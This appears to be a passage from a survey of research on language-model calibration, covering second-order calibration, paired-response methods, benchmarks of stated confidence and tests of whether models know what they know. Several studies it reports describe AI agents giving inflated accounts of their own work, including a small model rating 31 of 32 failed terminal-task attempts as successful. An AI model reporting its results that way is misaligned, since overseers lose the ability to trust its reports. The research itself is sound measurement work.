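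Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, discuss the error that arises when cases with the same confidence have different true probabilities, which is called grouping loss. For a calibrated forecast of m, the expected Brier score splits into two parts:

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The average of p(1 − p) is the part of the score due to chance, or aleatoric uncertainty. The variance of p is the part due to ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, and it equals the grouping loss. Here, the ignorance is about which questions the model can answer. The score of 0.25 comes entirely from chance in the coin-flip set and entirely from ignorance in the all-or-nothing set.

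Researchers can find some of this variation with only one answer per question, if they can guess which questions differ. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about citations for mathematical theorems. The two errors can cancel out and leave the model perfectly calibrated overall. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) split language models' answers by features such as the popularity of the question's subject, and found substantial grouping loss. But such a split only reveals differences between the chosen groups, while pairs of answers also reveal variation that nobody thought to look for.

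### A predicted mean and a predicted variance

A predictor of yes-or-no outcomes is second-order calibrated if it gives each case a mean m and a variance σ², and both are correct among the cases that receive the same pair of numbers. The true probabilities of those cases must average m, and their variance must be σ². Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, measure the error as:

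error = average of |η₁ − m| + average of |η₂ − (m² + σ²)|

Here η₁ is the average true probability among cases with the same prediction, and η₂ is the average of its square. If a model gives the all-or-nothing questions a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0, its error is 0 + |0.5 − 0.25| = 0.25. With a variance of 0.25, its error would be 0.

Second-order calibration still doesn't require a predictor to tell different cases apart. In an equal mixture of coin-flip and all-or-nothing questions, p has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.125. A model that gave those two values for every question would be perfectly second-order calibrated, even though it couldn't tell which kind of question it was answering.

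A
 similar-sounding property, epistemic calibration, is much weaker in this respect. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) calls a predictor "epistemically calibrated" if, among all cases with the same predicted distribution of probabilities, the average outcome equals the mean of that distribution. This definition requires only one outcome per case. But a model could swap the variances, giving 0.25 to the coin-flip set and 0 to the all-or-nothing set, and still meet the definition, because the mean is 0.5 in both sets.

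### Predicting pairs

Training a model to predict the variance directly is hard because nobody observes the true probabilities. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) proved in *Experts Don't Cheat* that predicting pairs of responses is enough. Each calibrated predictor of pairs yields a second-order calibrated predictor of single responses, and the correspondence is one-to-one.

The reason is the same as in the table. Two responses to one input are independent, so the probability of a given pair is the product of their separate probabilities. A model that can't tell certain inputs apart has to average this product over all of them. The average product minus the product of the averages is the variance of the true probability across those inputs if the two responses are the same, or the covariance of their true probabilities if they differ.

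Johnson and colleagues compare this to cheating in an exam. A student who doesn't know the answer benefits from seeing a neighbour's paper, whereas an expert doesn't. They train a model to predict one expert response to an input, and then a second with the first in view. If seeing a response y makes the model expect y again, the variance of its true probability is:

variance = P(y) × [P(y again after seeing y) − P(y)]

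Suppose y is "the answer is right". In the all-or-nothing set, one right answer guarantees another, so the variance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. In the coin-flip set, a right answer doesn't help predict the next one, so the variance is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. Once trained, the model needs no further expert responses, because it can score its own response twice, once normally and once as if an expert had already given it.

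The variance also limits how far the true probability is likely to be from the prediction. For any β between 0 and 1, the two are within √(variance/β) of each other in at least a fraction 1 − β of cases. With β = 0.05, a variance of 0.0005 means that at least 95% of true probabilities are within 0.1 of the prediction. A variance of 0.25 gives a distance of 2.2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

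These results require two independent responses to exactly the same input and a model whose predictions of pairs are calibrated, but they don't assume any form for the true probabilities. Training on pairs encourages calibration but doesn't guarantee it. For yes-or-no outcomes, Johnson and colleagues also show how to build valid intervals from a miscalibrated model, using a separate set of paired responses. In both cases, the guarantee holds on average over many inputs, so a particular prediction may be far off.

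The main experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of small images, each labelled by more than 50 people. The models had to predict what share of people would choose each label, and how large the squared error of that prediction would be. The usual approach, training several networks and measuring their disagreement, greatly underestimated the error. An ensemble of eight predicted an error of 0.014, summed over the labels, but the actual error was 0.053. The best model trained on pairs predicted 0.054, and its actual error was 0.052.

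The researchers then made the task harder by scrambling the middle of each image and adding more classes. The ensemble's actual error rose to 0.148, but it still predicted an error of 0.014. The pair model predicted an error of 0.153, and its actual error was 0.150. The ensemble's ordinary calibration error was 0.03 on both versions of the task, so that measure did not show that its predictions had become much worse.

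In a second experiment, closer to language modelling, Johnson and colleagues trained a small transformer to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with a randomly chosen true statement. A low probability for "Sure, that's six" can mean either that the model doesn't know the digit or that there are many other true things to say. For digit 2,506, which the model hadn't learned, the probability of this sentence was about 0.008, and it rose to 0.032 once the model had seen it given as an expert's response. The ratio of the two, 0.25, measures the model's confidence while correcting for the choice of wording.

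When Johnson and colleagues used this measure to decide which statements to keep, the share of false statements was similar to or lower than with token probability or agreement among samples. The measure sometimes went above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and in rare cases it reached about 10,000. Their model had only 19 million parameters, and they left large models to future work.

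### More than two answers per question

Two sets of questions can have the same mean and variance in a model's accuracy and still differ in a way that matters to users. Suppose that in the first set, the model is always wrong on one quarter of the questions and gets each of the others right two times in three. In the second set, it is always right on one quarter and gets each of the others right one time in three. Average accuracy is 0.5 in both sets, and two answers to the same question are both right with probability 1/3 in both. But only the second set contains questions on which a user can fully rely on the model. Three answers per question would show the difference, since all three are right with probability 0.22 in the first set and 0.28 in the second.

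Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, therefore have the predictor give a whole distribution of true probabilities. A predictor is higher-order calibrated if the distribution it predicts for a case matches the actual distribution among all cases with the same prediction. Since nobody can observe that distribution directly, they collect k independent labels for each case and have the predictor match the distribution of the results. Setting k to 2 corresponds to the method of Johnson and colleagues.

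They prove that a predictor with an error of ε on the k-label data has an error of at most ε + L/(2√k) on the true distribution, where L is the number of possible labels. The error is the average distance that probability must move to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. For right-or-wrong outcomes, L is 2, so the extra term is 1/√k. This distance counts a change in the probability of "right" twice, because the probability of "wrong" changes by the same amount. Measured on the success rate alone, the extra error is at most 0.35 with two labels per case and 0.05 with a hundred.

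Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) observed this slow convergence in *ProbabilityBench*, where they knew the true probabilities because they had written the rules that generated every outcome. With few labels per case, a predictor could fit the k-label data well and still be much further from the true distribution than from those data.

Two labels, however, are enough for some purposes. Ahdritz and colleagues show that k labels determine the first k moments of the distribution (the averages of p, p² and so on up to the kth power). The part of the Brier score due to chance depends only on the first two moments, so pairs of labels are enough to estimate it. With a simple method that records the results for each group of cases, their bound implies that about 1,000 pairs per group are enough to estimate the distribution of pair results to within 0.05 with 95% probability.

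The theorems assume nothing about how the true probabilities arise, but they require independent labels for the same case. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out many applications. For example, a patient's illness happens only once, and no amount of data on other patients will help if the model can't tell those patients apart. The requirement is unusually easy to meet with language models, because an experimenter can ask one the same question as often as necessary.

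Ciosek and colleagues ask how many pairs it takes to measure a predictor's second-order error. Without further assumptions, no amount of data is enough in the worst case, because a predictor may almost never output exactly the same mean and variance twice. One solution is to sort the predictions into a fixed number of bins. They instead add a little random noise to each predicted mean and variance, which makes the true values change smoothly with the prediction, and then fit polynomials to the true values.

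With n pairs, the expected error of their estimate shrinks at least as fast as (log n)^1.5/√n, up to a constant that depends on the amount of noise. They prove that no method can do better than a constant times 1/√n in the worst case. The result covers only yes-or-no outcomes, with independent cases and two independent labels for each. The error bound applies to the noisy predictions, so a developer would have to use those in the product. Adding noise seems unnecessary for a language model that states round numbers such as 0.7 and 0.8, because the numbers already form bins. Ciosek and colleagues note that fixed bins also give an error of order 1/√n.

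The same procedure can correct a poor variance estimate. In a simulation with 20,000 pairs, it reduced the second-order error of a badly trained ensemble from 0.37 to 0.04. Another test used 300 items, each with votes from 20 people, to see how well the procedure could find items on which two new voters would disagree. Among the 5% of items it chose to audit, there were 46 disagreements per 100 audited. Correcting only the mean gave 31, and perfect knowledge of the voters would have given 50. The votes were real, but the researchers constructed the confidence scores to make the mean alone useless, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

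### Other meanings of "second-order"

Psychologists and neuroscientists use "second-order" for a theory of where confidence comes from. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), confidence is first-order if it is a direct readout of the signal that produced the answer, and second-order if a separate computation evaluates the answer. Second-order calibration, by contrast, is a property of the confidence numbers, regardless of how they were produced.

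The term can also refer to how well a model's confidence tracks its own errors. The two ideas are related, since a separate evaluation could detect a mistake that a direct readout would miss. But sensitivity to errors is a matter of discrimination, and a model can be second-order calibrated without having any. For example, a model that gives every all-or-nothing question a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 is perfectly second-order calibrated but can't identify any of its errors.

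### The missing test

No one appears to have published a test of whether a language model's stated confidence is second-order calibrated. The work on grouping loss comes close, but it compares groups of questions and doesn't ask the model how much its success rate varies.

*ProbabilityBench* is the closest recent test of the probabilities that models report. Dai and colleagues gave 16 models short descriptions of invented cases, such as a company that might default on its debts, along with 25 other cases and their outcomes. They compared each model's probability with the exact one. A model that reported the overall default rate every time, like the forecaster in Bali, would score badly. But the models didn't state a variance, and the questions were about outside events, not the models' own answers.

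To test self-prediction, an experimenter could ask a model how likely it is to answer a question correctly, and how likely two fresh attempts are both to be correct. The right replies would be 0.5 and 0.25 for a coin-flip question, and 0.5 and 0.5 for an all-or-nothing question if the model can't tell whether it is in the half it always gets right or the half it always gets wrong. The experimenter would then collect pairs of answers in separate conversations, at the model's usual temperature. Kadavath and colleagues already sampled repeated answers to each question to get what they call ground-truth P(IK), so the data are not hard to collect.

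An experimenter can identify some replies as incoherent before collecting any answers. If a model gives itself a 0.7 chance of being right on one attempt, its chance of being right on both of two attempts must be at least 0.7² = 0.49 and at most 0.7, so a reply of 0.4 would be incoherent.

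## Stated confidence scored against right and wrong answers

The most common experiment on stated confidence needs only one answer per question. Researchers ask a model for an answer and the probability that it is right, mark the answer right or wrong, and compare the stated probabilities with accuracy over many questions.

Early results were mixed. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Xiong and colleagues found the same year that stated confidence was often too high, but that calibration tended to improve as models became more capable, according to the summary in *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

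### Short questions with known answers

For a more recent test, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private to keep them out of training data. A quarter are spatial puzzles and another quarter precise calculations. The rest ask for exact words from well-known books, or for facts that a model could hardly have learned, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times, giving a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. A human volunteer took the same test with internet access and one minute per question.

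The table shows some of the paper's results. I added the last column, c(1 − c), which is the Brier score each model would have got by stating its overall accuracy c every time.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score if constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
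| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but more of Gemini's comes from answering questions correctly. Claude's stated confidence scores 0.079 better than giving the same number for every question, about twice Gemini's improvement. The volunteer's improvement is the largest, at 0.103.

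ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with someone who guesses at random and always states 25%, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. This sounds damning, but the guesser has an easy job, because a guess among four options is wrong three times in four. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five, and its confidence was still more useful than a constant number. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than its own constant. Nearly all its confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little to do with whether it was right.

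On the unknowable questions, the better models mostly stated 25% confidence but were right far more often than that. This makes 25% too low as a self-prediction, but whether it was too low as a commitment depends on why the models chose their answers. A model that picks green because kiosks are often green has some evidence for green and should be more than 25% confident. The prompt may have contributed to the low numbers, since it defined 25 as a random guess among the four options.

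In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) registered their analysis plan in advance, then tested 11 somewhat older models on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy differed greatly between easy and hard questions. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o stated 86% confidence on average and got 36% right. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, it stated 79% and got 93% right.

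People also show this pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. If confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder, confidence will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even if the average is about right.

The law school and SAT questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test called LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. They tell a model, for example, that an American man has reached age 25, and ask it to guess his age at death and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability for any guess. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the actual probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the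 actual probability was 92.0%.

Reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on LifeEval. The correlation between stated and actual probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only answers with no such signs.

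LifeEval is a good test of calibration, but it can't separate commitment from self-prediction. The prompt describes a man only by his sex and minimum age, so the model's confidence in a guess about him should equal the fraction of such men for whom the guess is true. That fraction is also the guess's success rate, so the right confidence is the same under either interpretation.

Models also state their confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scale Labs ranks models by accuracy and also reports a calibration error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging so large gaps count for more. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported much lower calibration errors for those two models than for earlier ones.

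Lower calibration errors on this exam are hard to interpret because accuracy has risen too. The highest score listed in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* is 55.5%, for Claude Fable 5. If a model stated 90% confidence in every answer, raising its accuracy from 10% to 55% would reduce its calibration error from 80 points to 35 without any change in how it states confidence.

### Forecasts of success on longer tasks

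When a task takes many steps, researchers can ask the model for its confidence before, during or after the work. Before the work starts, there is no answer to judge, so the number can only be a forecast of how an attempt will go, as with P(IK). Afterwards, the model can judge whether a particular piece of work is correct, as with P(True). A number given halfway through combines a judgement of the work so far with a forecast of the rest.

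Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to forecast their own success on 1,140 short Python tasks. They turned off reasoning in the models that had it, since a model could otherwise solve the task before making its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better forecasters, except within the Claude family.

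*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) reports a similar test on tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a terminal. It compared GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, with two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model made its forecast from the task description alone, and the researchers then ran up to 32 attempts at every task. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average forecast was too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points.

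For one of these tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, or 81%, and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A model could make Qwen3.5-9B's mistake by judging how hard a task looks in general without considering its own abilities.

A forecast of this kind also needs to state how many attempts it covers. On the easier benchmark, Tmax-9B succeeded in 55.1% of single attempts but solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. A user who can check the results and try again cares about the second figure.

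A model's judgement can be less accurate after the work than before it, even though the model has more information by then. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance of success. After reading the logs of its 32 attempts, it rated 31 of them as successful, when only one was. Suvarna and colleagues chose this task as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, more systematically compared estimates made before, during and after the work. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files of a real software project. One agent did the work, and a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, the second agent could only read the project's files. During the work, it saw the steps taken so far, and afterwards it saw the finished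 change. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | Actual success | Before | Three-quarters through | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the finished work didn't help the agents tell good changes from bad ones. AUROC was 0.62 before the work and 0.58 after it for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, these drops could be due to chance, though they appear in all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the task required an exact setting name that it could not look up. The reviewer then saw tidy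 code and gave 82%, but the code failed.

The estimates made three-quarters of the way through look better calibrated on average, but they weren't much more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% at the one-quarter point to 17% at the three-quarter point, and it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed. Its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, so a developer who used the later estimates to stop failing runs early would do little better than chance. Gemini was the exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

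Looking for bugs lowered every model's confidence. For GPT, the drop was about the same for working and failing code, so a simple correction to the original numbers would have worked better. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell further on failing code, which is what a developer would want, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Stating each agent's actual success rate every time would have been better self-prediction than any of these before-and-after estimates, as measured by the Brier score, where lower is better. For GPT, a constant 35% would have scored 0.23, while its best estimates scored 0.31. The corresponding scores are 0.20 and 0.26 for Claude, and 0.17 and 0.51 for Gemini. However, a constant estimate can't help anyone decide which changes to check, because it is the same for every change.

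Barkan and colleagues had ten models fix problems in software projects and state their confidence after every tool call, such as running a command. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas the estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment fell. The two experiments used different tasks and models, but they also differed in which agent gave the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent to look for signs of confusion in the first. It would be worth running both versions on the same tasks.

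Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models act on their forecasts. They offered each model a series of nine contracts to write Python code, paying $1 for code that worked and charging $1 for code that didn't. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. At any given level of earnings, models nearly always accepted if the stated chance was above some threshold and declined otherwise. The researchers conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the models' estimates, but that the estimates were too optimistic.

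To reach this conclusion, they worked out how much each model seemed to value money. If u(w) is the value of having w dollars and p is the threshold, a model whose stated chance is exactly p should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

A model that maximizes only average profit would have a threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.8 means that losing a dollar counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as much as gaining one. All the models' thresholds implied some risk aversion.

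This is weaker evidence of rationality than it sounds. For any thresholds between 0 and 1, the equation gives a u that rises with money, so the models could hardly have failed that part of the test. Their consistent use of the thresholds is more informative, but it has two explanations. A model might act on its stated 80% and be risk-averse, or it might state 80% and act as if the chance were 50%. On the commitment reading, the second model has a serious fault, but this experiment can't distinguish it from the first. The models also stated their confidence and decision in the same reply, which probably made it easier to keep the two consistent.

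### How the result depends on the question

Stated confidence can change with whose answer the model is told it is judging. In one question set, Michael and colleagues gave models a short passage, a question and an answer, and told them that the answer was their own. The answers actually came from the dataset, and only 52% were correct. Average stated confidence was 54% for OpenAI's o3 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's high confidence is partly justified if it is read as a self-prediction, because a model that usually gets such questions right should assign high confidence to an answer presented as its own. It is not justified as a commitment, since Claude could have checked the answer against the passage.

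Kim and Kang asked five small open models how confident they were in supplied answers, without mentioning who wrote them. A correct answer got only 0.056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of pairs the two got the same. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's. Spelling had a larger effect than either, with the standard form of a correct answer getting 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. The models did reject absurd answers, so they weren't ignoring the answers altogether.

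Models don't always rate their own code as more likely to be correct than another model's. In a small comparison on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT gave its own code a 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's code 51%. Gemini gave its own code 72% and GPT's 91%.

The format of the reply also makes a difference. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for one number. Michael and colleagues did the same in three of their question sets, but in the three multiple-choice sets they asked for a probability for every option. Models tend to round these numbers, as people do, which limits how finely their confidences can distinguish between questions. On LifeEval, 91.4% of the confidences from models without reasoning were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models.

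Researchers also have to decide what to do when a model gives no usable answer. When several models refused to quote from copyrighted books, ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each refusal as a random guess at 25%. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable answer, which reduced their law school set from 230 questions to 86. Those 86 may not be typical of the original set.

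Comparisons between stated confidence and token probability are especially sensitive to the prompt. In Kim and Kang's experiment, stated confidence had the higher AUROC when they measured token probability after a bare question. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess gave token probability the higher AUROC, by 0.019 on average. Switching from the bare question to the prompt that also asked for a confidence clearly changed which method was better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

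Token probability has a further problem when a model reasons before answering. Once the model has written that the answer must be C, it will give the token "C" a very high probability, however doubtful the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues had planned to test token probabilities against correct answers, but gave less weight to this comparison once they noticed this problem.

### Two models with the same calibration curve

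Even a carefully run experiment of this kind can't show whether a model is judging the question or reporting its record. Suppose two models answer the same 2,000 questions, half about capital cities and half about the dates of treaties, and give identical answers. For half of the questions of each type, they recall supporting details as well as the answer. For the other half, they recall only the answer. They get the following numbers right:

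| | Details recalled | Only the answer recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 500 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Treaties | 400 of 500 | 300 of 500 |

The evidence model states 0.9 if it recalls details about a question and 0.7 if it doesn't. The record model states its past success rate on that type of question, which is 0.9 for capitals and 0.7 for treaties.

Each model states a confidence of 0.9 on 1,000 questions and gets 900 of them right, and states 0.7 on the other 1,000 and gets 700 right. Their calibration curves are identical and perfect. The models also have the same Brier score, 0.15, and the same AUROC, about 0.66, because these measures depend only on the number of right and wrong answers at each confidence level.

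An auditor who sorts the answers by question type can tell the two models apart. The evidence model's answers at 0.9 include both capitals, which are all correct, and treaties, which are correct 80% of the time. The record model states 0.9 only for capitals. But a third model that kept separate tallies for answers with and without supporting details, regardless of question type, would state the same numbers as the evidence model, and no analysis of these logs could distinguish them.

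The auditor would have to change what the models know, as in the original treaty example. A history book page that gives a different date for the treaty should lower the evidence model's confidence but leave the record model's at 0.7. A new tally with only 50% of treaty answers right would move the record model's confidence to 0.5 but leave the evidence model's unchanged.

Real models may be harder to classify. If Roush's rule is right, a model that takes a stance on the treaty should also take account of the tally, and a model that forecasts its own success well would expect to be wrong more often when a history book contradicts it. So the auditor should also ask about the same date when someone else suggests it, because a tally of the model's own answers doesn't apply to a stranger's suggestion. A model that is judging the treaty should give 1848 the same probability whoever suggests it,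 unless the source is itself evidence about the date.

Michael and colleagues point out a related limitation in their own questions. A model that is too confident in an answer may be too sure of the facts or may overestimate its own ability, and asking how likely the answer is to be correct can't separate the two. They suggest also asking the model to estimate its total score on a test and to say how confident it is in that estimate.

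Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment resembles the test with a tally. Each model could see whether its earlier code had worked, and the researchers chose the tasks so that it could do only half of them. By the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above 50%. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to make more money, but mainly by accepting fewer contracts rather than by choosing much better ones. A model that reported its record would have moved closer to 50%, but it had at most eight earlier results to go on, all from contracts it had accepted.

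## Tests of whether models know what they know

Calibration curves can't show whether a model judges each question or reports its record. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied two probabilities that allow a more direct test. P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is correct, is close to the commitment reading, although it doesn't require the model to act on its judgement. P(IK), the probability that the model will answer correctly, is a self-prediction about repeated attempts at one question.

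P(True) and P(IK) can move in opposite directions. In the treaty example, the history book page that gives 1851 should lower P(True) for the answer 1848 but raise P(IK), because the model would now answer 1851 and probably be right.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) was the probability the model gave to "(A)". Most values were close to 50% and poorly calibrated when the prompt had no worked examples, but calibration was reasonably good with 20 examples. Larger models generally did better, though the largest had 52 billion parameters and was far weaker than current models.

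For short answers, showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. This result is hard to assign to either reading, because the other attempts are both rival answers to compare with the one in question and a small sample of how consistently the model answers. The models had no explicit way of knowing that the text was their own, so P(True) was a judgement of the answer, regardless of who wrote it.

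P(IK) required training. For each question from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model gave 30 answers at a temperature of 1. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The training loss for a forecast of p was then:

loss = −20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 2/3, the share of correct answers. The forecast came from an added output head, a small component that computes one number from the model's internal activity at the last token of the question, so P(IK) in these experiments was not a verbalized confidence. The researchers also tried training the model to write a percentage, but they dropped that approach after seeing no major gains in early experiments.

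One version was trained on TriviaQA alone and another on four kinds of task. Neither training set included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives results for the largest model. AUROC here measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model usually gets right from the rest.

| | AUROC, trivia training | Brier score, trivia training | AUROC, four-task training | Brier score, four-task training |
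|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (completing a story) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model was very good at separating the arithmetic problems it could solve from those it couldn't, but it gave them the wrong probabilities. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities for almost every item, and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 0.5. A model with a general sense of its own abilities should have done better on an unfamiliar task. Training on all four tasks largely fixed these problems, which suggests that the forecasts depended heavily on having seen the model's results on the same kind of task.

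P(IK) did respond to new information, though. The largest model's P(IK) for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, even though the training questions had come without articles. Correct hints for maths problems also raised P(IK) more than incorrect ones did, and hints meant for a different problem lowered it. An estimate based only on past success by topic would not have changed in any of these cases.

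A high P(IK) doesn't always indicate knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A composite number is a product of two smaller whole numbers, and 74 of the hundred qualify. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) target would be about 0.75 even if it did not understand the word "composite". On the self-prediction reading, 0.75 would be an accurate forecast. But a model that understood the question should have a P(True) close to 1 for 51 and close to 0 for 53.

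### Knowing oneself or knowing what is hard

A model could also learn to forecast its success by learning which questions are hard in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, that had the same architecture and 12 billion parameters each but were trained on different text. They trained each model to predict its own success, then looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right (650 for A and 826 for B).

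| | Average P(IK) on questions only A got right | Average P(IK) on questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher values to the group of questions it could answer. If the forecasts had reflected only general difficulty, both models would have given higher values to the same group. The differences are small (0.055 for A and 0.068 for B), and they don't show that either model had special access to its own state. Each was trained on its own record, so B might have learned from the labels that it does well on sport questions, for example.

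The researchers therefore trained copies of both models on A's record, and further copies of both on B's record. Both models were trained on the same labels each time, so any remaining advantage had to come from the starting model. For predicting A's success, the AUROC was 0.863 whichever model they started from. For predicting B's, it was 0.872 starting from B and 0.846 starting from A. On average, starting from the model being predicted raised the AUROC by 0.013.

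Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained simple classifiers to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using either the target's internal activity as it read the question or another model's. On the full test sets, the target's own activity gave no consistent advantage. For Gemma-2-9B, one of the three main models, it did give a small advantage on factual questions, but Gemma's activity also predicted the other models' success very well.

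Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems, so one model can predict another's success well by predicting its own. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, predictions from the target model's own activity were better than the outside model's, by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC for the three main models. They found no such advantage in maths. They suggest that success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorised, whereas any model can estimate the difficulty of a maths problem from its text.

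This is evidence of model-specific information, but the choice of questions probably exaggerates how much there is. Activity in the other model that predicts its own success usually predicts the target's success too, but it predicts the target's failure on questions that exactly one of them answers correctly. A user also can't select these questions in advance, because that requires knowing which answers are right.

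Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. When the predicting model could see the answer, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers. In this kind of task, which is essentially P(True), knowing more about the world helped more than having written the answer.

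When they saw only the question, Llama and Qwen were about equally good at predicting whether Llama would answer correctly, with accuracies of 77.6% and 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have scored about the same. These figures are therefore weak evidence against self-knowledge. AUROC would have been a better measure for this comparison.

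### Privileged access

People usually know whether they are hungry without observing their own behavior, which philosophers call privileged access. A model would need such access to know something about itself that an equally well-informed observer could not work out. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that could correctly report its own temperature setting after writing a sentence, but without privileged access. A different model could infer the temperature just as well from the same prompt and sentence, and the first model's reports followed the style of the text rather than the actual setting.

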